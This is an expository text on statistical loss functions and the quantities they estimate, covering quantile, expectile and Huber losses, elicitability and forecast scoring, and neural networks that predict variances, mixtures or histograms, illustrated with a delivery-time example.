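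With γ = 2, Miller and colleagues' condition fails. The slope of the loss, divided by the error q − t, is (1 − q)/q − 2 log q for a late order and q/(1 − q) − 2 log(1 − q) for a punctual one. At q = 0.3, this ratio is 4.7 for a late order and 1.1 for a punctual one, about a fourfold difference. The output therefore rises above the true probability of 0.3 and settles at about 0.42.

For two classes with γ = 2, the outputs are too close to one half unless the true probability is exactly one half, 0 or 1. With many classes, the output for the most likely class can instead be too high. If one of 100 classes has a probability of 0.088 and the rest share the remainder equally, the minimiser gives that class 0.10. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that, in general, minimising focal loss still identifies the most likely class, but the loss is not strictly proper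 and can produce both underconfident and overconfident classifiers.

The distortion is reversible. At the minimum, the true probability of each class is proportional to 1/g(q_k), where

g(q) = (1 − q)^γ/q − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) log q

so one can compute 1/g for every output and rescale the results to add up to one. For the outputs 0.42 and 0.58 this gives back 0.30 and 0.70. The 2020 paper proposes a transformation that recovers the true probabilities from the minimiser in this way, and in its experiments the transformation improved the probability estimates of trained networks. Its guarantee covers only the exact population minimiser, so it cannot remove errors that come from limited data or incomplete training.

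## 1978 to 2011: matching the loss to the quantity wanted

Suppose the delivery firm promises each customer a time, and each minute late costs it four times as much as each minute early. Neither the mean nor the median delivery time minimizes its expected cost. The firm already knows the distribution exactly, so a better noise model would not help. It has to work out which summary of the distribution fits its costs, and which loss trains a model to predict that summary. Econometricians and forecasters developed most of the theory for this between 1978 and 2011.

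### Pinball loss

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, generalised absolute error by charging different prices for errors in the two directions. For a level τ between 0 and 1 and an error u = y − f, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

Many people now call this loss function pinball loss. Its graph is a tilted V. With τ = 0.8, each minute of lateness adds 0.8 to the loss and each minute of earliness adds 0.2, which matches the firm's ratio of four to one. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

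To find the minimiser, raise the prediction a slightly. The loss grows at the rate 1 − τ in cases where Y is at or below a, and falls at the rate τ in the others. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ) P(Y ≤ a) − τ P(Y > a) = P(Y ≤ a) − τ

The slope of the expected pinball loss is negative until the share of cases at or below a reaches τ, so the minimiser is the τ-quantile. Of the kind-A deliveries, 70% take at most 20 minutes and 90% take at most 30, so the 0.8 quantile is 30 minutes. With τ = 0.8, the expected loss is 9.4 for a promise of 30 minutes, compared with 9.6 for the mean of 28 and 10.4 for either 20 or 40.

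Pinball loss also has a noise model. Gourieroux and colleagues write out the skewed Laplace density

p(y|x) = τ(1 − τ)β exp(−β ρ_τ(y − f(x)))

whose NLL is β times the pinball loss plus a constant, if β is fixed. Under this density exactly a share τ of the targets falls below f(x). The derivation above did not use it, though, and it describes the deliveries badly: with τ = 0.8 it peaks at 30 minutes, whereas the most common time is 10.

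In *Quantile regression 40 years on*, Koenker (2017) traces the tilted loss for a single quantity back to Edgeworth in 1888. Edgeworth also dropped Boscovich's condition that the errors sum to zero. Median regression was then little used until the 1950s, when people recognised it as a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. Koenker knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who thought other quantiles worth modelling in a regression. He and Gilbert Bassett noticed that if a linear model with p parameters includes an intercept, the number N of cases strictly below the fit satisfies N ≤ τn ≤ N + p, barring coincidences in the data. For example, a 0.8-quantile line through 1,000 orders has between 798 and 800 of them below it. They took longer to work out error bars. Their first formula for the distribution of the estimates summed over every possible subset of p observations, and they showed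 only later that the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

The fitted slopes can differ between quantiles. Suppose deliveries of x kilometres take 12 + 4x minutes on average, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 2 + x minutes. The 0.9 quantile is then about 14.6 + 5.3x and the 0.1 quantile about 9.4 + 2.7x, so an extra kilometre adds almost twice as much time to a slow delivery as to a quick one. A model of the mean gives only the average effect of 4 minutes.

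Extreme quantiles need more data for the same precision. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, gives the large-sample variance of the sample τ-quantile as τ(1 − τ)/(n × density²), with the density taken at that quantile. For Gaussian data this is 1.57σ²/n at the median and 13.9σ²/n at the 0.99 quantile, so a firm promising a time it will miss on only one order in a hundred needs about nine times as many records as it would to estimate the median equally precisely.

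### Expectiles and Huber loss

Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, tilted the squared error in the same way, with weight τ on squared errors when the target is above the prediction and 1 − τ when it is below. Statisticians call the minimiser the τ-expectile. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ × E[max(Y − a, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(a − Y, 0)]

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. For the deliveries, the 0.8 expectile is 49.2 minutes. Averaged over all deliveries, the overrun beyond that time is 7.1 minutes and the time to spare is 28.3 minutes, four times as much. Unlike a quantile, an expectile depends on how far away the cases on each side are, as well as how many there are. If the two-hour deliveries took four hours, the 0.8 quantile would stay at 30 minutes and the 0.8 expectile would rise to 86.

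Powell and Newey recommended expectiles partly because they are much simpler to calculate than regression quantiles. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) repeats this argument and adds that sample expectiles vary smoothly and make better use of the data. However, the meaning of an expectile is less familiar. A customer can understand a quantile such as "80% of orders arrive by then", but few would know what to do with a ratio of average overruns.

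Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, the reprint of a 1964 paper, started from the noise instead. The paper considers data that are mostly Gaussian with some contamination, and looks for estimators between the sample mean and the sample median that resist it best. The loss that now carries Huber's name is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

h(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ a, and a|u| − a²/2 if |u| > a

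As an NLL, the Huber loss corresponds to noise with a Gaussian centre and Laplace tails. Its minimiser is the prediction at which the errors average zero once errors beyond ±a are clipped to ±a. Taggart (2022) proves in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* that this minimiser approaches the median as a goes to zero and the mean as a grows without limit. At intermediate values of a, it can lie outside the range between the median and the mean. For the deliveries, the minimiser is 19.7 minutes at a = 1, 17.5 at a = 7.5, 21.1 at a = 30 and 24.4 at a = 60, and it equals the mean of 28 once a reaches 92.

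Taggart works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which chose Huber loss because of how the public reacts to forecast errors, not because of noise. The bureau had asked its forecasters for a daily maximum temperature without saying whether it wanted the mean, the median or some other summary. After considering the public's reactions, a team there concluded that five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and that an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast is better than errors of 8°C and 4°C.

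| Average loss | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect, one error of 4°C | 9°C, then perfect | 8°C, then 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Squared error | 1.0 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Huber loss, a = 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

Absolute error gets the first comparison wrong and squared error the second. Huber loss with a = 3 agrees with both preferences.

### All the losses for a mean, and all the losses for a quantile

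Forecasters call a loss consistent for a summary if reporting that summary always minimises the expected loss, and strictly consistent if no other report does as well. A summary is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent loss. Gneiting collects theorems that list every consistent loss for the most common summaries.

For the mean, they are the Bregman losses,

S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

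where φ is a convex function. The loss is the height of the curve φ at y above the tangent drawn at f. To see that it leads to the mean μ, subtract the expected loss at μ from the expected loss at any other prediction a. The terms in φ(Y) cancel, which leaves

φ(μ) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(μ − a)

and a convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this is never negative. If φ is strictly convex, it is zero only at a = μ.

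Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that every loss consistent for the mean has the Bregman form. His argument again uses targets with two values. It shows that the slope of the loss in f must be (f − y) times a factor that does not depend on y, and integrating this slope gives the Bregman form. Kent Osband later turned the argument into a general method. The theorem assumes that the loss is never negative, is zero for a perfect prediction, and is continuous in f, with a derivative in f that exists and is continuous wherever f ≠ y. It also requires the loss to be consistent for every distribution on a bounded part of the allowed interval. For strict consistency, the means of Y and φ(Y) must be finite.

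Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error, φ(y) = y log y gives half the Poisson deviance, and φ(y) = −log y gives half the gamma deviance, y/f − log(y/f) − 1. The NLLs in the 1984 theorem on means are Bregman losses, up to terms that depend only on the target, but a Bregman loss need not be the NLL of any noise model. Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference y − f, and the only symmetric one.

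Banerjee, Guo and Wang extended the result in 2005 to targets with several components, where the gradient of φ replaces its derivative. They assumed the loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to the target, whereas Osband and Stefan Reichelstein had assumed a continuous first derivative with respect to the prediction. Gneiting describes unifying and strengthening these versions as a hard open problem.

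For the τ-quantile, the consistent losses are the generalised piecewise linear ones,

S(f, y) = (1[f ≥ y] − τ) × (g(f) − g(y))

where g is a function that never decreases and 1[f ≥ y] is one if f ≥ y and zero otherwise. This result, due to Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000, needs the same conditions on the loss as Savage's theorem. The loss is strictly consistent if g always increases and g(Y) has a finite mean. With g(y) = y it is pinball loss. Any other g amounts to pinball loss on a transformed scale, and this still leads to the quantile because an increasing transformation keeps the cases in the same order. A bounded g even covers distributions whose mean is infinite.

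Komunjer (2005), in *Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Quantiles*, proved that if the model can represent the true conditional quantile, maximum likelihood recovers it under every noise distribution exactly when the assumed density belongs to a particular family. Komunjer calls this family "tick-exponential", and it includes the skewed Laplace density. With this result and the 1984 theorem, an analyst can tell which likelihoods recover a mean and which recover a quantile when the noise model is false.

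### Three forecasters of a volatile asset

Gneiting's paper, posted in 2009 and published in 2011, opens with a simulation of what goes wrong when the loss and the summary do not match. The target is the daily value of a very volatile asset, Y = Z², where Z is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

σ²(today) = 0.20 × Z²(yesterday) + 0.75 × σ²(yesterday) + 0.05

The variance averages 1 over the long run. A "statistician" knows σ² each day and forecasts it, because it is the true conditional mean. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored each of them on 100,000 days. The last row of the table shows a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who also knows σ² and gives the best forecast for whichever loss is used.

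| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ outcome | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician (σ²) | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist (5) | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist (0.05) | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A pessimist who ignores all the information and always forecasts 0.05 has a mean absolute error of 0.96, against 0.97 for a statistician who forecasts the true conditional mean. The asset's value is the square of a Gaussian variable, so its distribution is strongly skewed. Its mean is σ², but its median is only 0.455σ², and on 68% of days the asset ends below its mean. The mean is therefore too high a forecast under absolute error, with an expected error of 0.97σ², compared with 0.86σ² for the median. Zero is too low, but its expected error is σ², barely worse than that of the mean, and a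 small positive forecast does slightly better than zero.

The best forecasts for the last two columns are stranger. When the score divides the error by the outcome, days on which the asset is almost worthless dominate the average, and the best forecast is a positive number as close to zero as possible. Mr. Bayes forecasts 10⁻¹⁰ and scores 1.00. When the score divides the error by the forecast instead, a larger forecast reduces the penalty for a given error. The best forecast is then 2.366σ², and the optimist scores better than the statistician.

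Under squared error, or any other strictly consistent loss for the mean, no forecaster with the same information can have a lower expected score than the statistician when predicting the asset's value.

### Summaries that no single loss finds

Some summaries are not elicitable because two distributions can have the same value of the summary while a mixture of them has a different value. If a loss is strictly consistent for a summary and two distributions both have the value t, then t minimises the expected loss under both. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of these two expected losses, so t minimises that too, and the mixture must also have the value t.

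The variance fails this test. A restaurant whose orders always take 10 minutes and one whose orders always take 20 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of their orders has a variance of 25. No loss on a single reported number can therefore have the variance as its minimiser for all distributions. (If the mean is known to be zero, as it nearly is for daily stock returns, the variance is just the mean of Y² and the problem disappears.)

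Conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average of the worst share 1 − α of outcomes, and banks use it to measure risk. For the deliveries with α = 0.8, the worst fifth consists of equal shares of 30 and 120 minutes, so its average is 75. It fails the same test. Take α = 0.5, so that the summary is the average of the slower half:

- Restaurant one takes 10 minutes for half its orders, 20 for a quarter and 60 for a quarter. Its slower half averages 40.
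- Restaurant two takes 30 minutes for half its orders and 40 for the rest. Its slower half also averages 40.
- An even mixture of their orders has a slower half that averages 42.5.

If the target takes only a few values, a loss of one for every wrong answer leads to the mode, the most probable value, as in the first table of replies. If the target has a continuous density, every answer is wrong with probability one, so that loss is useless. A loss of one only for errors larger than some width c leads to the middle of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. This point is close to the mode when c is small, but it is not the mode, and a very small c leaves few cases to learn from. Gneiting did not know whether another loss could do better. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, report that in general none can, even though the mode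 passes the mixture test.

Frongillo and Kash argue that the useful question is how many numbers a model has to output before the wanted summary can be calculated from them. For the variance the answer is two. Squared error on Y and on Y² gives the two means, 28 and 1,780 for the deliveries, and 1,780 − 28² = 996. Conditional value-at-risk also becomes available with a second number. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, reviews the proof by Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel that it is elicitable together with the α-quantile. For positive targets, one suitable loss on a quantile q and a tail average e is

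log e + w/e, where w = q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − α)

For any e, the expected value of w is lowest when q is the α-quantile, and this lowest value is the conditional value-at-risk. At that q, the expected loss is log e plus the conditional value-at-risk divided by e, which is lowest when e equals the conditional value-at-risk. For the deliveries with α = 0.8, the minimum is at q = 30 and e = 75.

Joint losses of this kind make training possible but do not fully solve the problem of comparing forecasts. A forecaster who reports q = 30 and e = 90 has an expected loss of 5.33. One who reports q = 100 and e = 75 has a higher expected loss, 5.78, even though 75 is the correct tail average, because the loss also depends on q.

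The skewed Laplace likelihood gives another way to calculate the tail average if its scale 1/β is free. The fitted scale is then the lowest expected pinball loss, which is 9.4 at τ = 0.8. Dividing this loss by 1 − τ and adding the mean again gives 28 + 9.4/0.2 = 75. In *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall*, Catania and Luati (2025) use a likelihood of this type to estimate the quantile and the tail average together, and show that the estimates are consistent for processes with a mean of zero.

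### Changing the target by accident

Analysts often transform a skewed target before training, or divide the error by the size of the target, and then treat the output as a mean. The table shows what such a model actually estimates for the deliveries.

| Loss | What minimises it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 28 |
| Absolute error | Median | 20 |
| Squared error on log time | Geometric mean | 19.7 |
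| Absolute error on log time | Median | 20 |
| Absolute error ÷ outcome | Median after weighting by 1/y | 10 |
| Squared error ÷ squared outcome | Mean after weighting by 1/y² | 12.6 |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | Median after weighting by y | 30 |
| Squared error ÷ squared forecast | Mean after weighting by y | 63.6 |

A model trained on log time with squared error learns the mean of the logarithm, 2.979. Converting this back to minutes gives e^2.979 = 19.7, the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean unless every delivery takes the same time. A manager who multiplies the geometric mean by 1,000 orders will underestimate the total delivery time by about 8,300 minutes.

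The remedy is to multiply the result by a correction factor. If the errors on the log scale are Gaussian with variance s², the factor is e^(s²/2). Here s² is 0.546 and the corrected prediction is 25.8 minutes, which is still too low because the logarithms are not Gaussian. Smearing avoids that assumption by using the average of e^(error) over the training cases as the factor. For kind-A orders this average is 1.424, and 19.7 × 1.424 = 28. But a single factor works only if the errors have the same distribution at every input. For kind-B orders, which take 15 or 25 minutes, the correct factor is 1.033. If the firm pools both kinds in their usual proportions, the factor is 1.307 and the predictions are 25.7 for A and 25.3 for B, instead of the correct 28 and 20.

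Training on the original scale is often simpler. A model can output e^(score), which keeps predictions positive, and estimate the mean directly by minimising the Poisson or gamma deviance. Quantiles don't need a correction because, as Arellano notes, the quantile of an increasing function of Y is that function of the quantile, so exponentiating the median of log time gives the median time.

The effect of percentage error is harder to notice because percentage error looks like a neutral way to put large and small targets on the same footing. Gneiting proves that multiplying a loss by a weight w(y) leaves the type of summary unchanged, but the summary is now of a distribution with probabilities proportional to w(y)p(y). Class weights change the distribution in the same way. Dividing the absolute error by y gives the four delivery times weights p(y)/y of 0.04, 0.015, 0.0067 and 0.0008. The 10-minute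 deliveries then hold 64% of the total weight, so the weighted median is 10 minutes.

Gneiting cites a 2007 survey of organisations in which 44% of respondents used absolute percentage error and 9% used squared error. The US Census Bureau planned to compare its population estimates with the 2010 census using both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting points out that no procedure can minimise both, because the two measures have different targets, and suggests that the bureau's leadership specify which target it wants.

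### Choosing a loss from the noise or from the use

Many textbooks, like the work of Fisher and Huber, start from the noise distribution when choosing a loss. The best argument for this is efficiency, because with symmetric noise an analyst can pick the loss that gives the more precise estimate without changing the target. Bassett and Koenker also argued for their own method on grounds of efficiency. They suggested estimators about as efficient as least squares under Gaussian noise and much more efficient under many other noise distributions.

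The argument can also hold for skewed data. Suppose the logarithm of the target is Gaussian, with a variance of 2. An analyst can estimate the mean of the target by averaging, or by fitting the Gaussian to the logarithms and calculating the mean from it. In large samples, the plain average needs about 60% more cases to reach the same precision. A good noise model is also useful when users have different loss functions, since the mean for a manager and a quantile for a customer can be calculated from the same fitted distribution.

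Gneiting starts from how the prediction will be used, because a false noise model can leave an error that more data won't remove. With 1,000 kind-A orders, the average delivery time has a standard error of 1 minute. The log-normal estimate settles at 25.8 minutes, about 2.2 minutes too low, however many orders the firm adds. If the manager had chosen Laplace noise because it fits the deliveries better than Gaussian noise, the model would have predicted 20 minutes.

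These positions conflict only when the noise model is wrong or the distribution is skewed, and they can be combined. The use determines the family of losses, for example the Bregman losses for a mean, and the analyst can choose a loss within that family based on beliefs about the noise. Gneiting reports that Andrew Patton and Kevin Sheppard recommend the gamma-type loss y/f − log(y/f) − 1 for comparing volatility forecasts, because statistical tests based on it detect differences more easily. If the analyst's belief about the noise is wrong, the loss still has the right target, provided the model can represent it.

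How a forecast will be used can also guide the choice among losses that share a target. Taggart describes a 2016 result by Werner Ehm and colleagues that every consistent loss for a quantile or an expectile is a weighted average of elementary losses, each tied to one threshold. Taggart extends this to Huber loss, whose elementary losses correspond to investment decisions with capped profits and capped financial losses. A weather service that cares most about heatwaves can therefore give more weight to the elementary losses with high temperature thresholds and keep the same target. Multiplying the whole loss by a weight that is larger for hot outcomes would change the target, as percentage error does.

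The delivery firm should first consider how it will use the predictions when choosing a loss, because one kind-A order in ten takes two hours and the total time matters. Choosing the loss based on the assumed noise distribution makes more sense when data are scarce and there is good reason to think the errors are symmetric, as with repeated measurements on one instrument.

### Forecast evaluation in 2025 and 2026

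Consistent losses have become the standard for comparing forecasts. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) describes squared error as the classical choice for the mean and pinball loss as the most popular for quantiles. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) applies Savage's theorem in machine learning and uses the fact that a consistent loss for a summary of a distribution also gives a proper loss for the whole distribution.

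Mismatches between the score and the forecast quantity still occur. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests scores on synthetic forecasters whose correct ranking is known. Absolute error is not consistent for the mean, and it gave the wrong ranking for mean forecasts. Switching to median forecasts restored the correct ranking, although one of the pairwise differences was not statistically significant. Pinball loss also gave the correct ranking for forecasts of the 0.9 quantile.

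Equitable scores give all constant forecasts the same expected score, and some meteorologists believed that they therefore discourage biased forecasts. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) recommends giving up this belief unless someone defines the bias and shows why equitable scores would discourage it. The paper advises people who check rainfall forecasts to decide what behaviour they want to encourage before they pick a score.

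A consistent loss ranks forecasts, but a single average doesn't explain the ranking. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split it into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the forecasts are corrected with a linear regression of outcomes on forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the best constant forecast, whose score is the uncertainty. This decomposition works for means and quantiles, and the paper gives the first significance tests for comparing its components between forecasters. In surveys of US inflation, professional forecasters and consumers were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better. The two groups' overall scores often did not differ significantly.

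In another application, Dimitriadis and Puke compared daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on a US stock-index future from 2008 to 2022.

| Model | Pinball score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value of calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (uses prices within the day) | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| GARCH (uses daily returns) | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 | 0.006 |
| Quantile of the past 250 days | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.321 |

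The model with the best score fails the calibration test most clearly, and only the one with the worst score passes. Banking regulation relies heavily on calibration tests, so a bank might have to reject the most informative forecasts and keep those that respond slowly when a crisis begins.

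## 1994 to 2026: networks that predict a whole distribution

A single predicted number doesn't show how much the targets vary. Suppose the restaurant next door always delivers in exactly 28 minutes. A model trained with squared error predicts 28 for both restaurants, but an order from the first has a 70% chance of arriving within 25 minutes, and an order from the one next door has no chance. In the 1990s researchers began giving networks enough outputs to describe a spread, several peaks or a whole histogram, and training them by maximum likelihood.

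### A predicted mean and variance

In 1994 David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed a network with two outputs for each input, the mean m(x) and the variance v(x) of a Gaussian. Up to a constant, the NLL of one case is

½ log v(x) + (y − m(x))²/(2v(x))

A larger v makes errors cheaper but raises the first term. If the true conditional mean and variance at some input are μ and σ², the expected NLL there is

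½ log v + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2v)

For any v, this is lowest at m = μ. With m = μ, the slope in v is (v − σ²)/(2v²), which is zero only at v = σ². So with unlimited data and a flexible network, the two outputs are the true conditional mean and variance. The noise can have any distribution with a finite variance above zero. The mean and variance are 28 and 996 for kind-A orders, and 20 and 25 for kind-B orders. No loss on a single output can find the variance, because the variance depends on the mean, which the other output supplies here.

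The fitted Gaussian only has to match the true distribution's mean and variance. For kind-A orders, with a mean of 28 and a variance of 996, it gives a 54% probability that an order takes more than 25 minutes, but the true probability is 30%. The Gaussian's 0.8 quantile is 54.6 minutes instead of 30.

### How a large variance slows the learning of the mean

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training can stop far from these minimisers. They fitted networks to the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Networks trained with squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but those trained with the Gaussian NLL and a predicted variance still missed part of the curve after 10 million. Changing the optimiser, the settings or the architecture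 did not reliably help.

The slope of the NLL in m explains why:

(m − y)/v

Early in training, the network has fitted little more than a straight line, and the predicted variance v has grown to match the remaining errors. Then the network begins to fit the wave in one region. The errors there shrink, v shrinks with them, and dividing by a small v makes that region's gradients large. There v approaches the noise variance, 0.0001, but it stays near the mean squared error, about 0.08, where the network still predicts a flat line through the wave. An error of a given size therefore counts about 800 times less in the badly fitted regions. In Seitzer and colleagues' run, this affected the predicted mean as if the badly fitted points had become about a hundred times rarer in the training data.

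Large errors raise the predicted variance whether they come from noise or a poor fit, and a higher variance gives those cases less weight when the network learns the mean. If the errors are noise, this is right, because the most precise estimate of a mean weights each case by one over its variance. But if they come from a curve that the network has not learned yet, the lower weight prevents it from learning the curve.

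Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each case by v^β, and the training program treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients. The slope in m becomes

(m − y)/v^(1−β)

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL. With β = 1, the mean gets the same gradients as under squared error, while the network still learns a variance. With β = 0.5, the 800-fold imbalance shrinks to 28-fold. The factor changes which inputs a limited network fits best, but an unrestricted network has the same optimum as before, because the expected gradients at each input are still zero at the true mean and variance. The loss value also stops being informative, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original NLL.

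With β = 0.5, the networks fitted the sine curve well. The next table gives results on 12 standard regression data sets and on a simulated robot arm that moves objects. "Best or tied" counts the data sets on which no other loss was significantly better.

| Loss | Accuracy: best or tied | Likelihood: best or tied | Robot arm: error (RMSE) | Robot arm: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL (β = 0) | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
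| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.00102 | 21.3 |
| Student-t NLL | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0.00117 | 30.4 |
| Squared error | 12 of 12 | – | 0.00103 | – |

On the 12 data sets, plain squared error gave the most accurate predictions of the mean, while the Student-t likelihood described the distribution best. In a simpler task with a sliding object, training with the Gaussian NLL had in effect ignored a fraction of the cases, which were the most important ones because they contained the physical interactions.

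### Later evidence on predicted variances

Researchers still disagree about how common this failure is. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see it when they trained until the mean had converged. They consider overfitting of the variance a more serious problem. A large network can fit every training target exactly, and the NLL then keeps falling as v goes to zero, which leaves the network far too confident on new data. In the paper's experiments, many existing methods worked well once the variances had been recalibrated on held-out data.

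*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) supports Seitzer and colleagues' explanation instead. It studies an instability in which a variance that should contract regularly does not. On one data set, the R² for regular contraction was 0.16 with the usual objective, 0.51 after longer training, 0.58 with the best of ten restarts and 0.95 with β-NLL. If too little training were the cause, longer training should have helped more.

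The "faithful" training method of Stirn and colleagues (2023) completely removes the variance's effect on how the network learns the mean. It learns the mean as it would under squared error, and the variance output uses the network's internal features but cannot change them. Jordahn and colleagues point out that these features may lack information the variance output needs. For example, if rain makes delivery times more variable but leaves their average unchanged, a network trained to predict only the mean may not represent rain in its last layer. *CAAL* (2026) uses both faithful training and β-NLL as baselines on atmospheric data.

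Their method trains the network to predict only the mean, then fits a simple variance model on held-out data, using features from several layers. For the internal energy of small molecules, this gave an NLL of −3.46, compared with −2.93 for ordinary joint training, and a slightly more accurate mean. For the molecules' polarisability, joint training gave both a better NLL and a more accurate mean.

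Predicting a variance can also improve the mean. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a scale output to three published models that forecast electricity prices in five markets. Squared or absolute error fell in 28 of 30 comparisons, and average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the model. Cataldo tuned the new versions separately, but one of them also improved on average with its old settings. Stirn and colleagues had found the opposite on four smaller networks, none of which forecast time series. The results may differ because electricity prices are much noisier at some times than at others, so weighting by the variance removes noise, whereas on a nearly noise-free curve it mostly hides a poor fit.

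### Two correct answers with a wrong average

A mean and a variance still describe only one peak. Bishop designed the mixture density network, presented in a 1994 technical report, for inverse problems, where one input can have several valid answers. A standard example is finding joint angles that let a robot arm reach a given point.

Take an arm with two links, each one metre long, fixed at the origin, and a target one metre to the right and one metre up. The arm can point its first link right and bend the elbow 90° upwards, so the joint angles are 0° and +90°. It can also point the first link up and bend the elbow to the right, with angles of 90° and −90°. If the training data contain both solutions equally often, squared error leads to the average of each angle, 45° and 0°. That is a straight arm, whose hand ends up 1.41 metres to the right and 1.41 metres up, 59 centimetres past the target.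 (The same kind of averaging blurs images predicted with squared error.)

A mixture density network outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

p(y|x) = π₁N(y; m₁, v₁) + … + π_K N(y; m_K, v_K)

A softmax keeps the weights π positive and makes them sum to one. The loss is −log p(y|x), and its slope in the centre m_k is

r_k (m_k − y)/v_k

where r_k is component k's share of the total density at y. Each target therefore mainly pulls the component that already explains it best, so one component can settle on each way of bending the elbow. With enough components, the mixture can approximate almost any density, and the logarithmic loss then leads to the true p(y|x). The mean of the mixture is still the useless straight arm, so a robot should use the centre of a single component.

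The likelihood can grow without limit during training, which is an even worse problem for a mixture than for one Gaussian. This happens when one component is centered exactly on a training target and its variance shrinks to zero, even if the other components fit the remaining data only moderately well. Programs therefore usually set a minimum variance.

### Cutting the target into bins

Another approach turns regression into classification. The programmer divides the target's range into bins, gives the network one softmax output per bin and trains it with cross-entropy. In the delivery example, with 5-minute bins, the loss is lowest when the network assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the bins containing 10, 20, 30 and 120 minutes. The network can represent a distribution of any shape, but not detail finer than the width of a bin.

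To calculate a mean, the program multiplies each probability by the middle of its bin and adds the results. Wide bins distort the mean. With 40-minute bins starting at zero, the first three delivery times fall in a bin centred at 20 and the last in one centred at 140, so the mean is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 140 = 32 minutes instead of 28.

Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, replaced the single correct bin with a small Gaussian centred on the target, so that neighbouring bins also get some probability. They called this the histogram loss, and the Gaussian version is now known as HL-Gauss. A follow-up by Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, proves that the minimiser is the true distribution, blurred by that Gaussian and then cut into bins. Its mean is within half a bin width of the true mean,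 provided that the bins extend far enough on both sides.

The blur doesn't change the mean but changes other properties of the distribution. If its standard deviation is 10 minutes, the variance for kind-A orders rises from 996 to 1,096, and the probability of taking more than 25 minutes rises from 0.30 to 0.36. Keeping the blur narrow or training on single bins gives more accurate probabilities.

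### Why bins can predict the mean better

In both studies the networks had 100 bins but gave only the mean. One task was to predict the position of an X-ray slice in a patient's body from 385 features of the image. The table gives the 2018 study's errors on new images.

| Training loss | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Absolute error | 0.162 | 0.389 |
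| Mixture density network | 0.180 | 0.284 |
| Softmax output with squared error | 0.127 | 0.224 |
| Single-bin targets | 0.280 | 0.633 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.090 | 0.200 |

In the 2024 repetition, HL-Gauss again had the lower absolute error, 0.098 compared with 0.176 for the model trained with squared error. But its root mean squared error was slightly higher, 0.274 compared with 0.267, and the figures varied a lot between runs. Squared error is the consistent score for a mean, so the evidence that HL-Gauss predicts the mean better on this task is weaker than it appears from the absolute errors.

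Such gains can't come mainly from better internal features, although a common explanation is that predicting a whole distribution forces a network to learn them. Imani and White tested this by freezing each network's features and retraining only the last layer with the other loss. Squared error had an absolute error of 2.92 with the features from HL-Gauss, far worse than the 0.191 it had with its own. HL-Gauss had an error of 0.203 with the features from squared error.

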